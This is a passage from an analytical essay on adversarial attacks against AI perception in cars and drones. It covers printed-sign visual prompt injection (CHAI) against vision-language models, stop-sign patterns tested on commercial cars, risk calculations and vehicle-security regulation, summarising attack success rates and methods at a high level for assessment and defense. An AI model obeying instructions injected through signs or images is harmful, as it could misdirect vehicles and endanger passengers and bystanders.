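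Controlling the outcome matters most when the attacker profits from one particular output and gains nothing from an error. Gilmer and colleagues describe an advertisement or voicemail that sounds innocent but makes a voice assistant unlock a security system or buy something. They point out that the disguise is useful only if somebody is listening and the assistant doesn't confirm the command aloud. An image that makes a computer agent copy a private key has a similar purpose. The attacker may be in another country and unable to use a simple physical method, such as putting a bag over a sign. Ordinary malware or a written instruction on a web page may still be easier than using an image.

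The obvious reason to attack a car this way would be to take a passenger or cargo somewhere the attacker chooses. Someone could plausibly want to do that, but adversarial patterns are a poor way to do it. The best evidence that they can make a car follow a chosen route is still a single wrong turn in a simulator. False roadworks could divert a car more simply, and researchers have already steered one through conventional hacking.

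Cost is a weaker objection to readable signs. Printing a sign like CHAI's costs little more than a bag, and designing one takes some skill but no access to the model's parameters. Signs can also give the attacker a choice of outcome, and they can target a drone in the air, which is harder to block with a cone. The objection by Gilmer and colleagues therefore applies more strongly to computed patterns than to visual prompt injection.

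### The cost of expertise

Computing power is often a small part of what an attack requires. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors. The organisers broke ties in favour of the team that had queried the detectors fewer times. The two winners used 320 queries but finished on the last of 42 days. One person, who came third, used 608 queries and finished on day 12. The winners had waited to see how others did, so 42 days overstates their work, but the query count alone still leaves out the time and knowledge each entry required.

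*Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents can devise attack algorithms that outperform existing ones, at least against language models to which they have full access. Attackers should therefore need less expertise in optimisation. However, Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who thought that building a tool to produce varied attacks without obvious telltale marks cost more than the optimisation. An attacker targeting a vehicle also has to print the pattern, put it in place and test whether it works from the road.

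Attackers can test patterns more easily on some vehicles than on others. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) examined documented attacks and found that real attackers typically start by finding a way to query the model without limit. The owner of a car with sign recognition can do something similar by showing it posters and watching the dashboard. Outsiders can't easily do this with a robotaxi, because the company owns it and they can see only how it behaves in traffic. But once one expert has a pattern that works, other people may need only a printer to use it, so the number of possible attackers could grow much faster than the number of experts.

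How common attacks become affects whether a more robust model is worth having. Raff and colleagues compare an ordinary model of accuracy A with a robust one that is less accurate by z. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust one handles attacked inputs as well as any others. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

z = A·r

where r is the share of inputs that are attacks. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model can afford to lose only 0.95 percentage points. Bunzel found an average loss of 7.6 points on one collection of small photographs, which would be worthwhile only if about 8% of inputs were attacks.

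Attacks on vehicles are surely much rarer than that, but each could do more harm than an ordinary error. Allowing for different costs, the same reasoning gives

cost of an attack error / cost of an ordinary error = (1 − r)·z / (r·(A − z))

If one input in a million is an attack, a defense that makes the model less accurate is worthwhile only if an error caused by an attack does at least about 87,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one. That is possible, because most of the frames a car misreads cause no harm, while a successful attack might kill someone. But ordinary errors can kill too, and a separate check on the distance to obstacles can limit the harm from both kinds of error without making the model less accurate.

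## How to assess a claim of escalation

A paper on a new attack usually leads with a single success rate. That number alone doesn't tell a reader whether attackers have gained more control over a system or whether anyone is in more danger. Six questions, asked in this order, cover most of what is missing:

1. Which grade of control did the researchers show, from disruption up to a chosen physical outcome?
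2. What access to the system did the attacker need?
3. How often did the same result occur without the attack?
4. Did the test run in a closed loop, on a system that the researchers had not modified?
5. Were the system's safety layers running?
6. Would a simpler attack do as well?

The grade of control comes first because a baseline or a closed-loop test is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a success. When a paper doesn't address one of these questions, the answer remains unknown. For example, a team that never connected its model to a vehicle has not shown whether the vehicle would follow the attacker's commands or remain safe.

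### A worked example

CHAI, the attack that uses printed signs to mislead drones and robot cars, is a good test of the method because its success rates are high. In their introduction, Burbano and colleagues report success rates of up to 95.5% for drone search, 72.8% for drone landing and 81.8% for the driving system DriveLM, which is the most important figure for cars. The 95.5% figure is hard to trace because the highest rate for drone search in their main results is 92.5%, and their conclusion gives "up to 93%".

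In the DriveLM test, the attacker chose a driving action, such as driving on instead of stopping, and the model named that action in its answer. This meets the chosen-action grade for the model's output. Only the drone landing test achieved a chosen physical outcome, and it did so in a simulator.

The attacker needed to query the same model and know its standing instructions. Burbano and colleagues argue that such instructions often leak or appear in product documentation. These access requirements therefore don't undermine the headline rate for a vehicle that runs a commercial model anyone can query. The paper gives no rate for a carmaker's private model.

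The rate without an attack makes a large difference to one of the two models. If p₁ is the rate with the sign and p₀ the rate without it, then

share of answers changed = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

This share estimates how often the sign changes an answer that was not already the one the attacker wanted, assuming that the sign never has the opposite effect. On pictures not used in the search, p₁ is 81.9% for GPT-4o and p₀ is 2.1%, so the share is about 82%, almost the same as p₁. For InternVL, p₁ is 51.3% and p₀ is 33.1%, so the share is only 27%, and the margins of error on the two rates overlap.

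The DriveLM test was not closed-loop, and it put DriveLM's questions to general-purpose models instead of a model trained to drive, so the success rate for a whole car is unknown. The success rate can be higher in a closed-loop test. In the landing test, it was 92% in closed-loop simulation and 71.4% on still pictures, although the two tests used different simulated scenes. Adding rain with a digital filter left GPT-4o's landing result almost unchanged at 72.0% and lowered its drone search result from 91.0% to 80.1%.

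The paper doesn't describe a separate safety layer in any of its tests. A distance check could reduce the 87.8% attack success rate on the robot car to zero, but it wouldn't prevent a wrong turn into an empty street. A reader has to work out which of the attacker's possible outcomes would get past the check.

Burbano and colleagues also tried a simpler version of their attack, a black and white sign with no search for better colours. The DriveLM rows cover only attempts to make the car drive on.

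| Task | Model | Plain sign | Fully optimised sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | GPT-4o | 25.5% | 72.8% |
| Drone landing | InternVL | 58.8% | 66.4% |
| Drone search | GPT-4o | 86.5% | 92.0% |
| Drone search | InternVL | 84.9% | 92.5% |
| DriveLM | GPT-4o | 66.2% | 84.2% |
| DriveLM | InternVL | 50.6% | 55.2% |

In five of the six cases, the plain sign came within 20 percentage points of the optimised one. This weakens any claim that optimisation is the main source of the danger. It doesn't make drones safer, though, because an attacker could skip most of the work.

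After all six questions, the 81.8% is still a valid measure of what GPT-4o answers, but the paper reports no figure for what a car would do.

### Risk as a product

A success rate is one factor in a longer calculation. The expected harm from an attack in a year is

R = N · P(O | A) · P(V | O, A) · P(H | V, O, A) · C

N is the number of attempts and C is the cost of the harm. A means that the attack is in place, O that the model gives the attacker's output, V that the vehicle acts on it, and H that harm follows. The vertical bar means "given that". If the model gives the output in 80% of attempts, the vehicle acts on it in 10% of those cases, and harm follows in 20% of those, then 1.6% of attempts cause harm. Finding the risk that the attack adds also requires subtracting the harm that would have happened without it.

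The result is usually very uncertain. If N and the last two probabilities could each be half or double the best guess, the highest estimate of R is 64 times the lowest. The formula is still useful because it shows which factor nobody has measured. In most attack papers, that factor is P(V | O, A), the chance that the vehicle acts on the model's error.

This chance depends on the attack as well as the vehicle, so a car that ignored nearly all the errors caused by earlier attacks may not ignore those caused by a new one. The 2023 simulator study by Wang and colleagues shows this. The table gives the share of frames in which one detector, YOLOv5, missed a stop sign under the original FTE attack and under the version redesigned around the car.

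| | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 20 metres away | 0.3% | 47.2% |
| 20 to 25 metres away | 11.8% | 93.4% |
| 25 to 30 metres away | 51.6% | 99.7% |
| 30 to 35 metres away | 96.1% | 100% |
| Average over the whole approach | 41.0% | 62.3% |
| Car ran the sign at 35 mph | 0 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 runs |

Using the old discount, we would have predicted no violations from the new attack, but the car ran the stop sign every time. The outcome depended on misses just beyond the car's 20-metre stopping distance, which rose about eightfold while the average miss rate rose by half. The old discount reflected the distances at which the old attack happened to fail. The redesigned attack also kept working when the team changed the car's tracker and braking settings, causing violations in about 98% of runs, compared with 18% for the original.

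Researchers can better estimate the missing factor by measuring it with an attack designed for the whole vehicle, or by replacing the model's output directly, as Wong and colleagues did, which sets P(O | A) to 1. An output-replacement test needs to cover many different outputs.

### How much a few runs can prove

Tests on real vehicles are slow and expensive, so researchers often do only a few runs. If an attack fails in all of n independent runs, the highest true success rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

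1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an attack fails in every trial, its true success rate could still be as high as 63% after three trials, 26% after ten and about 10% after thirty, using a one-sided 95% confidence bound. By the same standard, three successes in three trials are consistent with a true rate as low as 37%, and one success in one trial with a rate as low as 5%.

Wang and colleagues tested each combination of attack and commercial car three times. They say that earlier papers had tried each attack on a commercial car only once, and that they could not do the 30 or more runs per combination needed for proper statistics. Their overall result, that 28 of 30 combinations failed, is much more reliable than the result for any one car.

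### Comparing results over time

A claim of escalation describes a trend, so it needs comparable measurements. The task and the attacker's access should stay the same, the systems should be in current use, and the researchers should report failures as well as successes.

Transfer rates from different papers can give a false impression of escalation. The rates reported for three stop-sign attacks rose steeply from RP₂ in 2018 to SIB in 2019 and FTE in 2022, but each paper chose its own models and test conditions. On the same four commercial cars, FTE, the newest attack, was the only one that never worked.

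The even larger increase from the 6.67% success rate in that test to the 97% that Ma and colleagues reported in 2025 doesn't measure how much attackers improved in a year. Both tests used production cars, but the earlier attack hid a real sign and the later one made a false sign appear.

Comparing attacks with different levels of access can also hide escalation. In 2017, Chen and colleagues used full access to a captioning model to make it produce a chosen caption word for word in 95.8% of cases. In 2025, CHAI made GPT-4o output a chosen driving action in 81.9% of cases. The later success rate is lower, but the attacker no longer needed the model's parameters, and the output was now an instruction to a vehicle.

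Selective publication is harder to correct. Suppose that an attack works on one car model in ten, ten teams each test a different model, and only the team that succeeds publishes. The published success rate will be 100%. Selective publication may explain why FTE's original paper reported a success on one unnamed car while Wang and colleagues could not reproduce it on any of four. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by reporting every combination they tested.

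Targets also change, so a rise in success rates between two years may mean that attackers have improved or that the newer systems are easier to fool. Researchers can separate these causes by running the old and new attacks on both the old and new systems. Attackers have improved if the new attack does better than the old one on both systems, and systems have become more vulnerable if the old attack does better on the new system than on the old one. This test is difficult with commercial models because companies update or withdraw them, so the original target may no longer be available.

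### Two ways of extrapolating

Some forecasts assume that a demonstrated capability will spread, and there is good evidence for this. In 2017, sceptics took only two months to make a physical object that often fooled a detector. The stop-sign attacks failed completely at first, but caused violations in most runs after they were redesigned. In 2024, images that dictated a model's reply required full access to the model. A year later, printed signs could change the decisions of a closed model.

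Other forecasts assume that laboratory results fade in deployment, and there is good evidence for this too. Attacks transferred at an average rate of 51.6% in the original papers but 6.67% on commercial cars. Altered images were used to give commands to computer-use agents, but most of those commands never had their intended effect. In simulation, patches changed the waypoints of two driving agents but not how they drove.

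These findings are compatible because they measure different things. Most of the evidence for fading comes from trying an existing attack on a system, or part of a system, that the attack's designers had not allowed for. The evidence for spreading comes from what people achieved after studying the failure and trying again. For a known attack on a car that is on sale today, the 6.67% is a much better guide than the 51.6%. It is less reassuring for a car that will be on the road for fifteen years, because attackers will have all that time to study the car. The maker can update the software during those years, so the outcome also depends on whether the maker or the attackers learn faster.

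Repeating the commercial test could help settle the matter. Researchers would use the same cars, redesign the attacks using what the dashboards display, and report every attempt. If the success rate stayed near 7%, the case that the threat is fading would be much stronger. If it rose above 50%, the low 2024 figure would mostly reflect a lack of effort in designing the attacks.

Neither approach justifies claiming a higher grade of control. An attack that makes one car stop may well work on other cars, but even if it does, that is weak evidence that anyone will manage to choose a car's route, which is a different task.

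### Signs to watch

The thresholds below are matters of judgement, but a reader can check each of them against a published result.

| What to watch | Would raise concern | Would lower concern |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on production cars | One attack changes how at least half of five or more current models drive, in 5 of 10 runs or more on each | Attacks redesigned for the whole car fail in all 30 runs on each of five current models |
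| Breadth of choice | An outsider picks eight outcomes, and a vehicle or robot in a closed loop carries out most of them at least half the time | With full access to the model, attackers achieve no more than one of the eight |
| Readable signs and cars that drive with a vision-language-action model | A sign changes a production car's path in 5 of 10 runs, and a sign with irrelevant text does so in no more than one | Signs optimised on that same car have no effect in 30 runs |
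| Transfer to closed models | An image made on open models produces the exact chosen sentence for 10 of 100 random targets | The best current method succeeds for none of 300 targets |
| Checks outside the model | A carmaker removes the separate collision check from a driverless car | A carmaker publishes an output-replacement test in which its checks stop all of 1,000 varied harmful commands |
| Attacks in traffic | An investigator confirms one case that involved a computed pattern or a planted instruction | Published investigations of unexplained errors across a million automated cars find none |

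Readers need the numbers of runs to rule out luck. If a car makes a certain error in 10% of runs without an attack, it would make that error in five or more of ten runs by chance in only about one in 600 ten-run tests.

### What the official methods cover

Carmakers already have to assess security risks, and their methods overlap only partly with the six questions. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, engineers rate the feasibility of each attack path from "very low" to "high", as *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) explains. An attack that takes little effort gets a high rating. Engineers can measure this effort using five factors, which *Attack Feasibility*, a guide from the software vendor itemis, lists as elapsed time, specialist expertise, knowledge of the item, window of opportunity and equipment.

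CHAI would rate as fairly feasible on most of these criteria, since the attacker needs a printer, a public place and some time with a commercial model. The main obstacle is knowing the vehicle's standing instructions, so the rating would depend on how easily engineers think those could leak. The rating method also accounts well for simpler attacks. If engineers list putting a bag over a stop sign as a way to cause the same harm, that harm is already highly feasible, and a computed pattern adds little.

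The feasibility rating doesn't use probabilities of occurrence because, as itemis puts it, "attackers don't roll dice". This is a fair criticism of N in the risk formula, since one set of published instructions could take the number of attacks from zero to thousands, whereas tyres fail at a fairly steady rate. The criticism applies less to the other factors, which researchers can measure by experiment. The rating reflects reliability only indirectly, through the extra time an unreliable attack takes to succeed. It also doesn't distinguish an attacker who can choose among many outcomes from one who can cause only a single error.

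UN Regulation No. 155 makes a security assessment a condition of approval for new types of vehicle in the countries that apply it. The UK's Vehicle Certification Agency notes that the regulation's requirements map closely to the ISO standard (*Cyber Security and Software Updating*, last updated May 2026). Under the version in force since January 2025 (UNECE, *UN Regulation No. 155*, 2025), the manufacturer must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, test its security measures before approval, and report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its protections still work.

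The regulation lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, but altered road signs, adversarial patches and misleading text are not among them. The nearest entries are interference with sensors and manipulation of the information a sensor collects, such as by placing a magnet beside a gearbox sensor. A sticker on a stop sign, by contrast, doesn't touch the vehicle. The manufacturer must also consider "any other relevant risk", which should include attacks that researchers have demonstrated on production cars. However, the regulation defines cyber security as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, so a manufacturer might argue that a printed sign is not covered.

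Some of the listed protections don't suit these attacks either. The protection against information from an untrusted source requires the vehicle to verify that the messages it receives are authentic, but a road sign has no digital signature to verify. Approval authorities also test only a sample of the security measures and concentrate on risks that the assessment rates as high. If a manufacturer rates adversarial signs as a low risk, they may go untested. The annual reports could become the best record of real attacks, but they go to the authorities, and the regulation does not require anyone to publish them.

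Regulators are still revising the text. According to session reports excerpted by GlobalAutoRegs, the working group's September 2026 activities included proposals on vehicles built in several stages, arrangements for approval authorities, and separate approval of components. None of these topics is specific to adversarial inputs.

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, covers dangerous behaviour that results from inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware faults in a vehicle's AI. A misread sign is an inadequate output whether or not someone altered the sign, so the specification is relevant to how the vehicle limits the effects of the error. However, it focuses on failures, and an engineer who estimates how often dirt makes a sign unreadable will not learn what a person could achieve by choosing the worst possible pattern.

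*Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a taxonomy of attacks and defences. It sorts attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which helps with the questions about control and access. According to the OECD's summary, it has separate branches for predictive and generative AI. A sticker that fools a sign classifier would belong under evasion in the predictive branch, and a written sign that redirects a vision-language model would belong under indirect prompt injection in the generative branch. Someone who follows only one branch could miss the move from one kind of attack to the other. The taxonomy provides common terms, but a carmaker would still need to estimate for itself how likely an attack is to change what the car does.

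Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers the problem most explicitly. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs, and it lists adversarial examples among the attacks that technical measures must address where appropriate. It sets no maximum success rate for attacks and no test procedure. It also doesn't apply directly to cars that need type approval, because Article 2 exempts products under the EU's vehicle laws from most of the Act. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes certain detailed rules for AI safety components under those vehicle laws. Until such rules exist, a carmaker's duty to consider an adversarial road sign rests mainly on the phrase "any other relevant risk" in Regulation No. 155.
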